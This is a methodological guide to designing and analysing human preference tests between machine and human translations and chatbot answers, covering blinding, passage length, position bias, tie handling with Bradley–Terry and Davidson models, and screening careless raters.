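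### How to check whether the blinding held

Raters should guess which text in a pair a machine wrote only after their last vote, because the question reveals that a machine is involved. It is sensible to first ask what they think the study was about, then ask for the guess, how sure they are and why. Raters who bring up AI before anyone mentions it were probably thinking about it while they voted.

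The evaluation should report the percentage of right guesses, along with an interval and a table like the one above. If nearly everyone guesses that the machine wrote the version they dislike, the percentage mostly repeats the win rate.

A cleaner check is to have people other than the voters guess which text the machine wrote, as Sears and Weisberg did. These guessers have no preference to defend, and each can judge many pairs, which makes it easier to collect several hundred guesses. The evaluator can then see whether voters chose the machine's text less often in the pairs where it was easy to recognise. If they did, that doesn't prove recognition was the reason, since the machine's text may also have been worst in those pairs.

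Excluding raters who correctly guessed where the texts came from is a mistake. In LAIT, this would remove 17 comparisons, all of which favoured the human translation. Of the remaining 13, 11 favoured the machine translation, so a modest preference for human translation would become a large preference for machine translation. Excluding only the confident guessers is also a mistake if confident guessers tend to have strong preferences.

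If raters can tell where a text came from because of a stray file name or an odd style of quotation mark, the evaluator should remove the clue and repeat the comparison with new raters. But if the clue is in the prose itself, it has to stay. Readers in LAIT who guessed correctly mentioned literal renderings and run-on sentences, which are faults in the translation and fair reasons to vote against it. Trained writers who disliked fiction that a detector could recognise may likewise have been reacting to its clichés.

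In that case, the evaluator can measure how much raters' beliefs about where the texts came from affect their choices, by giving some new raters true labels and others swapped ones, all plainly worded, as in the Queneau experiment. Swapped labels deceive people, so the evaluator should tell the raters the truth afterwards, and a university study will need ethical approval. If labels move the win rate by seven points in either direction, a result such as TransAgents' 52% could easily be due to what readers suspected. The 68% of chunk choices that went to the human translations in LAIT would be much harder to explain that way.

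### When raters should see the label

Some tests should show raters where a text came from. A publisher that will print "translated by AI" on a book's cover wants to know how customers will respond to the book with that label. A blind test would measure which text people prefer when they don't know its origin, but the publisher's customers will know it. The raters should see the exact words that customers will see, because "Translated by AI and edited by Jane Smith" may get a different reaction from "AI-generated".

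It also matters what the raters are asked to do. *Preferences for Human vs. AI-Generated Stories* reports an experiment in which more than 650 Americans read a story that ChatGPT had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. The researchers told half of them the truth and told the other half that Brown had written it. People who knew an AI had written the story rated it lower, but they were willing to spend as much money and time on it as the others. A publisher that looked only at the ratings might wrongly expect the AI label to reduce sales. It would learn more by putting the labelled book on sale and counting how many people buy it.

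If the budget allows, one group can judge the texts without labels and another with labels that correctly state where each text came from. Suppose readers choose the machine translation 55% of the time without labels and 45% of the time with them. Improving the prose might not help much, because readers already like the text but object to its source. If they choose it 35% of the time in both groups, the publisher should work on the translation first.

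## How much text to show, and in what order

After removing the labels, the evaluator must still decide how much of each text to show raters and where to place each version. Either decision can change which version wins.

### Single sentences and whole articles

Raters used to judge translations one sentence at a time, largely because most systems translated that way. To test what this missed, Läubli and colleagues had the same professionals compare human and machine translations of Chinese news, both as single sentences and as whole articles. The researchers intended each rater to see any given text in only one of these forms.

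| Quality judged | Text shown | Chose machine | Tie | Chose human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Sentence | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Adequacy | Article | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| Fluency | Sentence | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| Fluency | Article | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

On adequacy, raters had no significant preference between the human and machine versions of single sentences, but they significantly preferred the human version of whole articles. On fluency, the machine version also got fewer votes when raters saw more text, but those votes shifted to ties rather than to the human version. If we treat every vote as independent, the change in adequacy is unlikely to be due to chance, but the change in fluency could be.

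One Chinese article names a Hong Kong festival in two consecutive sentences. The machine translation has "2016 Ullambana Cultural Festival" in the first and "2016 Python Cultural Festival" in the second. A reader who sees both sentences can tell that something is wrong, even without knowing Chinese, but one who sees only the second may accept the name as correct.

A system that translates each sentence separately can't keep a name consistent. Current models can take in thousands of words at once, and the agents that translated the LAIT novels checked for terms that changed between passages. The 12-point fall in the machine's adequacy votes was measured on a 2018 system, so a modern one might lose less. LAIT's results don't suggest that more text favours the human version, which won 63% of excerpt choices and 68% of chunk choices. But LAIT didn't test single sentences, the format that had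 helped the older systems most.

### What each length shows, and what it costs

The average LAIT opening has about 7,600 words in each version, and its sentences average 14 words. Someone who reads both versions once could make anywhere from one choice to several hundred, depending on how finely the evaluator divides the text.

| Text shown at one time | What readers can judge | What they are likely to miss | Choices per opening |
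|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | Grammar, choice of words | Names or tone that change between sentences | About 540 |
| 150 words | How sentences connect, who is speaking | Pacing, repetition over several pages | About 50 |
| 300 words | A short scene, consistency over a page | Pacing, weak passages elsewhere | About 26 |
| The whole opening | Pacing, immersion, whether the style becomes tiring | Exact wording, much of which they have forgotten | 1 |

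Short segments save less time than the last column suggests, because choosing takes time too. At 250 words a minute, reading both versions takes about an hour. At ten seconds per choice, 540 sentence choices would add an hour and a half.

Readers' explanations in LAIT changed with the length of the text. Smoothness, the main reason for preferring a human excerpt, came up in only 18% of the explanations for preferring a human chunk, about as often as clear or natural wording. Readers also wrote longer explanations for the excerpts, which had room for more reasons, so the length of the text probably accounts for only part of the difference.

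Segments should end at natural breaks in the text, and both versions should cover the same events. Ferstler and colleagues cut only between paragraphs, so their segments of the human translation ranged from 100 to 486 words. They had a model match each segment to the corresponding part of the machine translation, then checked every match by hand. Without that check, a reader might prefer one version because it includes the end of a conversation that the other cuts off.

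Chatbot answers are harder to cut, because the model determines their length as well as their content. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, asked experienced workers to rate models' answers to tasks from their own occupations. To limit the raters' reading, they told the models to stay within 700 words, and they acknowledge that this may have hurt answers to tasks that needed more. If the full answers are too long for a session, showing fewer of them is better than shortening them.

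### How length affects the chance of finding a preference

In LAIT, the human version's share of the votes was similar at both lengths, but only the chunk result was statistically significant, largely because readers made more choices between chunks. With 30 independent comparisons, one version must win at least 21 to be significant at the usual 5% level. If readers truly preferred the human version 68% of the time, it would win that many in only about half of studies that size. A study of long excerpts that finds no significant preference may therefore just be too small to detect one.

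The 772 chunk choices made a preference easier to detect, but they came from only fifteen people, so they provide much less evidence than 772 independent opinions would.

Readers also expressed stronger preferences about excerpts. They called one version clearly better in 23 of 30 excerpt comparisons (77%), but significantly better in only 259 of 772 chunk comparisons (34%). The two questions were worded differently, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. Still, small differences could plausibly add up over thirty pages, and people may feel surer of a choice after hours of reading.

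When both readers of a chunk thought their preferred version was significantly better, they chose the same version 80% of the time, compared with 64% over all chunks. Readers of whole excerpts also had strong preferences, but the two readers agreed on only six of fifteen books. Fifteen pairs are too few to show that people agree less about long texts, but the disagreements are a reason not to assume that one confident reader is typical.

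The same person can also change their preference depending on how much text they judge at once. In the small test of other target languages, the French reader preferred the machine's version of the whole excerpt, then chose the human version in 17 of 22 chunks. A publisher deciding which translation to print should give more weight to the excerpt vote, since customers will read the book that way. An editor looking for passages to revise will learn more from the chunks.

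An evaluator who wants both kinds of vote from the same readers should collect the excerpt vote first, as LAIT did, because readers who have compared the versions line by line can no longer read either one as a new story.

### Left and right, first and second

A text's position can mean where it appears on the screen or when it is read. In LAIT, readers saw the two versions of a whole excerpt one after the other, and the two versions of a chunk side by side. People who read English usually start on the left, so in side-by-side comparisons they normally read the left-hand text first.

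An evaluator who wants to separate the two effects can ask half the readers to start with the text on the right. Most evaluations don't need to know the cause of a position bias, only to stop it from favouring one system. There are two common ways to do this:

- **Random placement.** The software flips a coin for each pair. Over thousands of votes, each version will be on the left about half the time. Over 30 votes, there is about a one-in-ten chance that one version will get the left side at least 20 times.
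- **Counterbalancing.** The evaluator makes the split exactly even. LAIT did this with reading order, both for each book and for each reader, who started with the human translation for one of their two books.

Counterbalancing is better for small studies. The evaluator should still assign readers to an order at random, so that the keenest readers don't all start with the same version.

### How much position affects people

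Few studies measure position bias in human raters well. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked paid annotators to compare two chatbot answers to the same prompt. When the annotators' ratings were averaged, the second answer was preferred in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, a gap of 5.1 percentage points, and the rest were ties. Most of the gap came from slight preferences, which favored the second answer in 18.5% of tasks and the first in 14.8%.

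Wang and colleagues suggest that annotators may have favoured the answer they read last, or that stronger models may have supplied more of the second answers. The annotators also scored each answer's helpfulness, and the second answer scored higher in 39.3% of tasks, against 33.9% for the first. This fits the second explanation, but the annotators gave these scores while looking at the same two answers, so position may have influenced the scores too.

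Showing each pair in both orders avoids this problem, because the quality of the texts stays the same. In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) had 75 crowd workers each judge 15 pairs of answers in both orders, and counted an order bias whenever a worker chose the same position both times. For the position workers favoured more, this happened in 20% of pairs.

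Someone choosing by coin toss would pick the first answer both times in 25% of pairs and the second both times in another 25%. An evaluator therefore has to subtract one rate from the other to find any bias towards one position. Koo and colleagues give only the larger rate for people, 20%. If the other rate was also 20%, workers were inconsistent but had no overall bias. If it was zero, they chose the favoured position 60% of the time. The reported rate is compatible with either case and with anything in between.

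The workers may also have remembered some pairs and repeated their earlier choices, which would hide a bias. They had to open answer A before answer B, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reading order from the effects of the answers' labels and positions on the screen.

In *PRISM-X* (2026), people ranked answers from four models, shown in random order, so each position would have received about a quarter of the top ranks if position had no effect. People mildly favoured answers towards the right. Language models simulating users strongly favoured the first answer, so an evaluator can't use simulated users to estimate how much position will affect real ones.

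These results suggest that a text's position usually has a modest average effect on people's choices. That effect can still decide a close comparison, such as TransAgents' 52%, if one version is always in the favored position.

### What random placement does to the win rate

Suppose readers who compare the texts properly choose version A 60% of the time, but a fifth of all answers simply go to whatever is on the left. The other four-fifths give A 48% of all votes, because 0.8 × 60% is 48%. The result then depends on where the evaluator puts A:

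| Placement of A | From readers who compare | From answers that always go left | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on the left | 48% | 20% | 68% |
| Always on the right | 48% | 0% | 48% |
| Left or right at random | 48% | 10% | 58% |

Suppose readers who compare two versions prefer A 60% of the time, but a fifth of the answers come from careless readers who always pick the version on the left. If A is always on the right, it gets only 48% of the votes and loses. Random placement removes this systematic disadvantage, but A still gets 58% rather than 60% because the careless votes split evenly. A's lead over an even split shrinks from 10 points to 8, and detecting the smaller lead takes about 56% more votes. In general, if *p* is the true preference for A and *b* is the share of answers that depend only on position, random placement gives A an expected share of (1 − *b*)*p* + *b*/2.

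Counterbalancing has the same effect. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026), which tests the preferences of language models, shows every pair in both orders and counts a tie when the two results disagree. According to the paper, this cancels position bias but pulls the scores of position-sensitive models towards 50% and makes those scores less precise.

### Estimating the bias from the votes

To measure the pull, the evaluator can tabulate the votes by position. In the example above, 1,000 votes would look roughly like this:

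| | Chose A | Chose B |
|---|---|---|
| A on the left (500 votes) | 340 | 160 |
| A on the right (500 votes) | 240 | 260 |

Readers chose A 68% of the time when it was on the left and 48% of the time when it was on the right. The 20-point difference estimates the share of answers that depended on position. Dividing the 48% by the remaining 80% gives 60%, the estimated share of readers' other answers that favored A.

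The 20-point estimate has a margin of error of about 6 points. With 100 votes instead of 1,000, the margin would be about 19 points, so a study that small can't rule out position bias among its readers.

The correction also assumes that position matters equally for every pair. People may choose the left-hand text mainly when they can't decide, and there are hints of something similar in the slight preferences in HelpSteer2. If so, the corrected 60% describes only readers who had a preference. It is safer to report 58% as the result, with the position table beside it.

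Some readers' habit of picking the left text can cancel out others' habit of picking the right one in the table. If a tenth of answers go left regardless of the texts and another tenth go right, A wins 58% of the time on either side. The table then shows no bias, although A's win rate is pulled just as strongly towards 50%. A separate table for each reader can reveal anyone who nearly always picks the same side.

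The table works only if position was unrelated to quality. In *PerSo* (2026), a test of judgements about persuasion, the correct answer came second in most of the items people saw. A person who chose the second answer more often might therefore have been biased toward that position or might have been judging correctly.

The evaluator must also record where each text appeared on each reader's screen. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) combined three sets of human votes and then randomly relabelled the answers A and B. This was harmless for the paper's purpose, but random relabelling makes the votes split about evenly between A and B even if readers favoured one position on the screen, so the new labels can't reveal that bias.

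Correcting for order afterwards takes more work than randomising it. Mertens and colleagues collected 12,640 ratings with the five answers in a fixed order, then randomised the order for another 48,205. They estimated the effect of position and adjusted the earlier ratings for it, which barely changed their main result. But the two batches came from different periods, so the adjustment also had to allow for other differences between them.

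### What carries over from one passage to the next

Someone who reads a second version of a chapter already knows what happens, which may make that version seem clearer or duller. In LAIT, reading order had no significant effect on excerpt or chunk choices, though a study with 30 excerpt comparisons could easily miss a moderate effect.

Earlier passages can also affect how people judge later ones. *Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation* (2022) describes earlier work in which people judged how relevant documents were to a search. When the most relevant documents came first, people tended to underrate them, and the researchers recommended a random order. A later experiment found no order effect with lists of 5 or 75 documents, but the experimenters suspected that people with 75 documents were too tired to judge them carefully.

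Choosing between two versions of the same passage reduces this problem, since both come at the same point in the session and a dull previous scene or tiredness affects how readers judge both. An evaluator can therefore keep a novel's chapters in order, as Wu and colleagues did with the passages of each chapter. Shuffling the chapters would leave readers unsure who the characters are, and confused readers may choose whichever version explains more.

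With a fixed order, readers always judge the last passages when they are most tired. If a study uses several books, the evaluator can shuffle the books but keep the passages within each one in order. The evaluator can also record when each reader judged each passage to check whether choices changed during the session, as Läubli and colleagues recommend.

Switching the two versions between left and right for every passage also makes consistency hard to judge. A reader who notices that a character's name has changed can't tell whether one translator was inconsistent or the versions swapped places. Keeping each version on one side for a whole chapter solves this, but readers may then settle on a favourite side and stop comparing. It is better to switch sides for every passage when the question is about local wording, but when it is about consistency or pacing, it is better to switch only between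 chapters and give half the readers the opposite arrangement.

### What a rater should not see twice

The same reader shouldn't judge a passage in more than one condition. Läubli and colleagues discarded two raters' votes on sentences because some of those sentences had accidentally come from articles the raters also read in full. To compare two lengths fairly, an evaluator can divide the material in half. One group judges the first half as short passages and the second half as long ones, and another group does the reverse.

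The rule also applies when one system is compared with several alternatives. If a reader compares a model's translation with a human's and later with another model's, the first model's translation will be familiar the second time. It may seem better because it is easier to follow, or worse because the reader is bored with it. The two comparisons should use different readers or different passages.

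Deliberately repeating some pairs helps test whether readers are consistent. The repeats should be few and far apart, with the sides reversed, and only the first vote on each pair should count towards the win rate.

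## Forced choice, ties and "no preference"

Some readers may pick the left-hand text because they can't decide and the survey gives them no way to say so. An evaluator can add a third answer, such as "no preference", but must then decide how to count it. Suppose 100 readers compare translations A and B. Forty prefer A, 30 prefer B and 30 choose "no preference". A's win rate is 57% if the evaluator excludes the "no preference" answers, 55% if they are split equally between A and B, and 40% if they count only towards the total.

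### Four sets of answers

| Answers offered | What they show | What they hide | What a careless rater does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B only (forced choice) | Slight leanings | Indifference, and whether either text is any good | Adds votes to both sides about equally, if placement is random |
| A, B or a tie | How many readers see no difference worth a vote | Slight leanings, and whether the tied texts were good or bad | May click the tie every time |
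| A, B, "both good" or "both bad" | Whether the texts are acceptable | Slight leanings | May make both texts look better or worse than they are |
| "Slightly", "clearly" or "much" better | The size of a preference | That readers mean different things by "slightly" | May count several times over by choosing the end of the scale |

A study can use more than one format. Ferstler and colleagues allowed ties only on LAIT's questions about dialogue and word choice, and readers rarely chose them. Readers preferred the human version 17 to 9 on dialogue, with 4 ties, and 18 to 10 on word choice, with 2 ties.

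The harm careless raters do depends on how the evaluator handles ties. Suppose 10 of the 30 "no preference" answers came from people who clicked the last box without reading. If the evaluator ignores ties, those answers have no effect on A's 57%. If ties count against A, they lower its win rate from 44% to 40%. With a forced choice, the same people would have added about five votes to each side, and the evaluator couldn't have told those votes from the others.

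Strength ratings need even more care because the weights given to them can change the winner. If the 40 readers who chose A thought it slightly better and the 30 who chose B thought it much better, A wins the vote. But if "slightly" counts as 1 and "much" as 3, as in the HelpSteer2 annotations of chatbot answers, B wins by 90 points to 40. The data don't show that a strong preference is worth three slight ones, so the evaluator should also report the plain vote.

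### What people choose when they have to

The main argument for forcing a choice is that people who would call a tie may still lean one way. Over many votes, their leanings add up and pure guesses cancel out. Wang and colleagues gave HelpSteer2's annotators no tie option, to discourage them from avoiding a decision and to make them look harder at small differences.

Two experiments varied the option itself, though neither used preferences between texts. In the first, Hui and Berberich (2021), in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, asked crowd workers which of two web pages was more relevant to a search. They collected one set of answers with a tie option and one without, and combined at least three workers' answers into a verdict on each pair. Trained assessors had already graded the pages. These are the results for pairs in which the assessors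 had graded one page higher:

| | Chose the higher-graded page | Called a tie | Chose the lower-graded page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie allowed | 62% | 31% | 7% |
| Forced choice | 81% | – | 19% |

Removing the tie option eliminated the 31% of verdicts that had been ties, and raised the share of right answers by roughly 20 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by roughly 12. The extra verdicts were therefore right a little over 60% of the time. Where the assessors had graded two pages equally, forced verdicts split 47 to 53, close to the even split one would hope for.

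Workers also agreed with each other more without the tie option (a kappa of 0.50) than with it (0.25). Hui and Berberich found that workers disagreed mostly about whether a difference was large enough to count, and much less about which page was better. A tie option requires workers to make that judgment in every comparison. Clear instructions might help, for example "Choose 'no preference' only if you would be equally happy to read either version."

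Jenadeleh, Zagermann and colleagues (2023), in *Relaxed forced choice improves performance of visual quality assessment methods*, tested a "not sure" option on a task with a known correct answer. They showed crowd workers two images full of dots and asked which had more. In every pair, one image had 300 dots and the other had 302 to 340. Each worker judged 40 pairs with a "not sure" button and 40 without it.

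The 235 workers whose answers were kept pressed "not sure" 931 times, in 10% of their answers. Without the button, the same people gave 603 more right answers and 328 more wrong ones, so about 65% of the extra answers were right. The margin of error is around 13 points, but 65% is close to the figure for web pages.

Jenadeleh and colleagues nevertheless favour offering the button. When they counted each "not sure" as half right and half wrong, the results followed the true number of dots more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.87 compared with 0.83. Workers also found the task slightly less mentally demanding, although their overall workload scores did not differ significantly. People needed an estimated 27.1 extra dots to notice a difference with the button and 25.2 without it, so win rates from the two formats aren't directly comparable.

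These experiments suggest that, for the 100 readers of A and B, a forced choice might have sent about 19 of the 30 undecided votes to the better translation. If that is A, the result becomes 59 to 41, which is stronger evidence than 40 to 30. If the 30 readers have no preference, it becomes about 55 to 45, which is slightly weaker evidence. Forcing a choice gives stronger evidence here if more than about 53% of undecided readers lean towards the better version. That seems likely for most pairs of translations, but the experiments asked questions about web pages and dots that had right answers, so their results may not apply to readers' taste.

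Preference data are harder to interpret. When Wang and colleagues' annotators had given two chatbot answers the same helpfulness rating, they still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. The researchers take this as a sign that forced comparisons pick up finer differences than ratings do. Some of that consistency could arise by chance. Each task had three to five annotators, and the team kept the three most similar judgements. If every annotator had tossed a coin to decide which answer was "slightly better", three annotators would all have agreed a quarter of the time, and at least three out of five would always have agreed.

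### When a forced winner means little

When readers are forced to choose, a 50 to 50 result can mean that they have no preference, or that half strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B. A publisher might save money by printing only one version in the first case, but print both in the second.

But some people who have no preference will still choose a text when they are given a "no preference" button. In the dot experiment, the hardest pairs had 300 dots against 302. Workers pressed "not sure" for only 14% of these pairs, although those who did choose were right barely more than half the time. Food researchers have long known about this. *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* (Christensen, Ennis and colleagues, 2014) points out that many people who taste two identical samples still report a preference. The share who do so varies with the type of product.

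Evaluators can measure this baseline by including some pairs in which the same system produced both translations independently. If 60% of readers state a preference in those pairs, and 70% do when the translations come from two different systems, comparing the systems has revealed few extra preferences.

Forced choice also produces a winner when both texts are bad. For that reason, Wang and colleagues let annotators answer "Neither response is valid", and excluded those answers. The voting website Chatbot Arena offered both "tie" and "both are bad" buttons during the period studied in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), and each received between a sixth and a fifth of the votes. With a single tie button, a developer could not have told whether visitors were satisfied with both answers or with neither.

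How often readers vote "both are bad" depends on what they expect. Chen and colleagues examined 1.26 million votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed. In the fourteen pairs that voters compared often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The share of ties did not change, and in 2024 the stronger model's share of the remaining votes stayed flat. The rise also appeared among votes by the same people, so a change of audience can't fully explain it. Voters had apparently become harder to please as chatbots improved. An evaluator can compare "both are bad" rates within one study, but shouldn't compare them with last year's unless the new readers also judge some of last year's pairs.

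A tie may also be due more to the passage than to the two systems. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) reports that, in three sets of chatbot votes where 30–40% of comparisons were draws, draws were more common on very easy questions and on questions with objective answers. The same is likely in translation, where two translators may both write "She nodded". Such passages lower both versions' win rates if ties stay in the total.

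### How 40, 30 and 30 become a win rate

| Treatment of the 30 ties | A's win rate | Assumption about undecided readers |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 40 of 70, or 57.1% | They would have voted like everyone else, or don't matter |
| Give half to each side | 55 of 100, or 55% | They would have tossed a coin |
| Count them against A | 40 of 100, or 40% | A must win outright |

None of these is wrong, but 50% is the break-even point only for the first two. If 30% of readers call a tie and the rest divide evenly, each version wins 35% when ties count against it, so A's 40% is a lead. Testing that 40% against 50% gives a p-value of 0.057, which is nearly significant evidence against A, even though more readers preferred A than B.

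The right test here is a sign test, which ignores the ties and compares 40 with 30. Its p-value is the probability that 70 tosses of a fair coin would split at least this unevenly. The exact value is 0.28, and a common approximation gives 0.23. Either way, the votes don't show that readers in general prefer A.

Splitting the ties evenly doesn't add evidence, because A is still ahead by ten readers. Market researchers sometimes divide ties in proportion to the other votes, a method that the trade magazine Quirk's also describes. A then gets about 57 of 100 votes, the same percentage as when the evaluator drops the ties. But a test on 100 votes would give a p-value of 0.19, which makes the evidence look stronger even though no more readers expressed a preference.

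The choice matters most when systems are close, because readers then call the most ties. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) found a median tie rate of 11.4% across well-sampled pairs of models on Chatbot Arena. The median was 21.1% among pairs in which neither model won more than 60% of the decisive votes.

In one study of literary translation, the way ties are counted changes the win rate by as much as 22 percentage points. Wu, Wieting and Smith (2026), in *Learning from Many Voices*, hired 48 translators to compare English translations of French passages. They could answer "tied" if two translations were equally good or equally bad. In one comparison, 12 of the translators judged the output of two versions of the same model, trained on different sets of human translations. They preferred one model's translations in 48.7% of votes and the other's in 20.2%, and called 31.1%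 ties. The preferred model's win rate is 71% if ties are excluded, 64% if they are split evenly and 49% if they count against it. Readers can calculate all three rates because the paper gives the full breakdown.

A "tie" can also result from combining several readers' answers. Under the voting rule that Wu and colleagues used for TransAgents, a passage counted as a tie if two readers chose each version and a fifth had no preference. Wang and colleagues gave their annotators no tie button, but averaging the answers still produced ties in 22% of tasks. These ties reflect disagreement among readers rather than indifference.

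### Modelling ties: Bradley–Terry and Davidson

With more than two systems, evaluators often fit a Bradley–Terry model, which gives every system a single positive number for its strength. If *a* is the strength of A and *b* the strength of B, the probability that a reader prefers A is

*a* / (*a* + *b*).

Only the ratio of *a* to *b* matters, so we can set *b* to 1. In the example, A won 40 of the 70 decisive votes. Setting *a* / (*a* + 1) equal to 40/70 gives *a* = 4/3. The 95% interval for this ratio is about 0.8 to 2.1, which includes 1, the value for equal strength.

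The model can be used to estimate preferences between systems that readers never compared directly. If B is twice as strong as a third system C, then A should be 8/3 times as strong as C and beat it 73% of the time. This works only if one scale can describe readers' preferences. It fails if, for example, readers tend to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Bradley–Terry has no place for ties. In 1970 the statistician Roger Davidson added one more number, ν (the Greek letter nu), which is zero or greater and describes how readily readers call a tie. The three probabilities are

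- reader prefers A: *a* / *D*
- reader prefers B: *b* / *D*
- reader calls a tie: ν√(*ab*) / *D*

where *D* = *a* + *b* + ν√(*ab*), so that the three add up to 1. If ν is 0, there are no ties and the model is Bradley–Terry again.

We can fit the example by hand. Dividing the first probability by the second gives *a*/*b*, which must equal 40/30, so the strength ratio is again 4/3. Dividing the probability of a tie by the square root of the product of the other two gives ν. From the votes, that is 30 / √(40 × 30) = 30 / 34.6, or about 0.87.

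We can check this by setting *a* = 4/3 and *b* = 1. Then √(*ab*) is about 1.155, and 0.866 times that is 1. *D* is therefore 4/3 + 1 + 1, or 10/3, and the three probabilities are 40%, 30% and 30%, as observed.

With only two systems, the model always fits exactly, so fitting it adds no information. With several, it uses a single ν for all pairs and predicts fewer ties between systems whose strengths differ more. With ν at 0.87, equal systems should tie 30% of the time, and systems with strengths of 9 and 1 should tie 21% of the time. The pattern Lee found goes in the same direction. But the model doesn't account for passages like "She nodded", which produce ties between any two competent translators.

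Splitting the ties and fitting plain Bradley–Terry is simpler, but it gives a ratio of 55/45, or 1.22, instead of 1.33. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) describes the same problem in 10,000 simulated experiments, where splitting "no preference" votes narrowed the intervals but made real differences look too small.

### What to report about ties

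A reader of the results needs to know:

- the exact answers on the screen, and any instructions about when to choose a tie
- the number of votes for each answer, with "both good" and "both bad" kept apart
- how ties enter the win rate, and what win rate two equally popular texts would get
- whether a tie means that one reader had no preference or that several readers disagreed

The full counts matter most, because readers can calculate the other figures from them. In *Machine Translation of Novels in the Age of Transformer*, Toral, Oliver and Ribas Ballestín (2020) had two professional translators compare passages from three novels and allowed them to rate two versions as equal. The results chart shows how often the human version won and how often the two were rated equal, but not how often the machine version won. One sentence is enough to report the results in the example: "Of 100 readers,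 40 preferred A, 30 preferred B and 30 had no preference; among those who chose, A won 57% (95% interval 45–68%)."

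## Screening out careless and machine-written answers

A vote of 40, 30 and 30 means little unless the 100 readers read both translations. Some may have clicked without reading, always picked the left-hand text, misunderstood the question or let a language model answer. The evaluator never received these people's judgement, so their answers don't show that they are poor judges.

How bad answers distort the result depends on their cause. If the two texts appear in random order, careless clicks only pull the result towards an even split. Someone who thinks the task is to spot the machine's text may vote for the wrong version every time. Answers generated by a language model add votes for whatever kind of writing the model tends to choose.

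| Failure | Possible checks | Who can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Not reading | Reading time; a pair with one obviously damaged text | People who read one version and skim the other |
| Always clicking one side | Votes by side; repeated pairs with the sides swapped | People who click at random |
| Misunderstanding the task | A password in the instructions; a practice pair; written reasons | People who read the instructions but took them the wrong way |
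| Letting a language model answer | Records of typing and pasting; instructions only a machine can see | People who ask a model which box to tick, then tick it themselves |

### Is 20 seconds long enough?

In the TransAgents survey, Wu and colleagues dropped responses that SurveyMonkey's software had marked as low quality, people who chose the same option every time, and answers given in under 20 seconds.

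The 20-second minimum was too short to show that people had read the texts. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English fiction at 260 words a minute on average. At that speed, two 150-word passages take 69 seconds, before any time for choosing. In 20 seconds, an average reader gets through 87 words, a little over half of the first passage.

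The filter therefore caught only people who had read almost nothing. Someone who read one version properly and glanced at the other would have passed easily. We can't work out from the arithmetic how many such answers remained, but passing the filter is poor evidence of careful reading.

A 69-second limit would be too strict, because many careful readers are faster than average and the second version of a scene may take less time to read than the first. A limit of 45 seconds, which allows for 400 words a minute, is a reasonable compromise. The limit works better when applied to each rater's median time than to single answers. People choose quickly when one version is clearly worse, so dropping every quick answer would remove some of the clearest preferences.

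The same-option filter was safer. With about eleven passages in a chapter and the sides swapped at random, an honest reader who always had a preference would pick the same side every time in only about one chapter in a thousand. But the filter may have removed people who honestly had no preference on any passage, and it would miss someone who clicked left ten times out of eleven.

### What went wrong on Mechanical Turk

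The best-known warning about careless raters is *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021). The researchers paid workers 20 cents to rate a story of up to 150 words for grammar, coherence, relevance and likability. Reddit users wrote half of the stories, and GPT-2, a weak model by today's standards, generated the rest.

Mechanical Turk's time records were misleading because workers opened many tasks at once and then submitted them one after another. The site recorded an average of 360 seconds per story for one worker, but when Karpinska and colleagues measured the time between that worker's submissions, the average was 22 seconds and the median was 13. At 22 seconds a story, the worker was earning about $33 an hour, so paying by the item gave workers a financial incentive not to read.

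Removing every worker whose median time was below 40 seconds discarded 42% of the ratings on average, and between 20% and 72% in individual experiments. This minimum was twice as long as Wu and colleagues', for half as much text, although these workers also had four ratings to give.

Choosing workers with good records didn't solve the problem. The time limit still removed 35% of ratings from workers with at least 10,000 approved tasks and a 99% approval rate. Clients rarely reject work, so nearly everyone has a high approval rate. A few workers also supplied more than half of the ratings, so Karpinska and colleagues recommend limiting how many items each person rates.

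When workers saw only one kind of story, they gave GPT-2 about the same scores as the human writers. When they saw a human story and a GPT-2 story together, they rated the human one higher for coherence (3.83 against 3.39 out of 5) and relevance (3.49 against 2.70). Three English teachers noticed the difference even without seeing the stories together, and they cost $187.50 per 200 stories, compared with $144 for the workers. Showing two texts at once, as a preference evaluation does, therefore avoids part of the problem, but it doesn't fix answers from people who read neither text.

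### Attention checks and repeated pairs

An attention check is an item that anyone paying attention will answer correctly. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) put one in every task and threw out the responses of workers who failed it. In a preference evaluation, the check can be an ordinary-looking pair in which one version switches to a different book partway through. The switch should come late in the passage, so that people can't pass by reading only the first line.

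A reader who guesses between the two texts in a check passes it half the time, so one check is not enough. Suppose careful readers get 5% of checks wrong. With four checks and no mistakes allowed, 6% of guessers pass, but 19% of careful readers fail. With six checks and one mistake allowed, 11% of guessers pass and only 3% of careful readers fail.

Passing these checks shows that raters paid attention, but they may still judge quality poorly. The WMT contest in 2020 removed ratings from people who failed its quality controls, leaving an average of 0.86 ratings per Chinese–English segment, according to Freitag and colleagues. The crowd workers who passed still ranked a human translation last, and professionals later reversed that ranking.

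Repeating a pair with the sides swapped helps find people who always click one side, because they contradict themselves every time. It is a bad way to identify random clicking, because honest readers also change their minds about close pairs. A reader with a 60% chance of choosing text A each time will make the same choice twice on 52% of such pairs, and someone clicking at random will do so on 50%.

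### Passwords and written reasons

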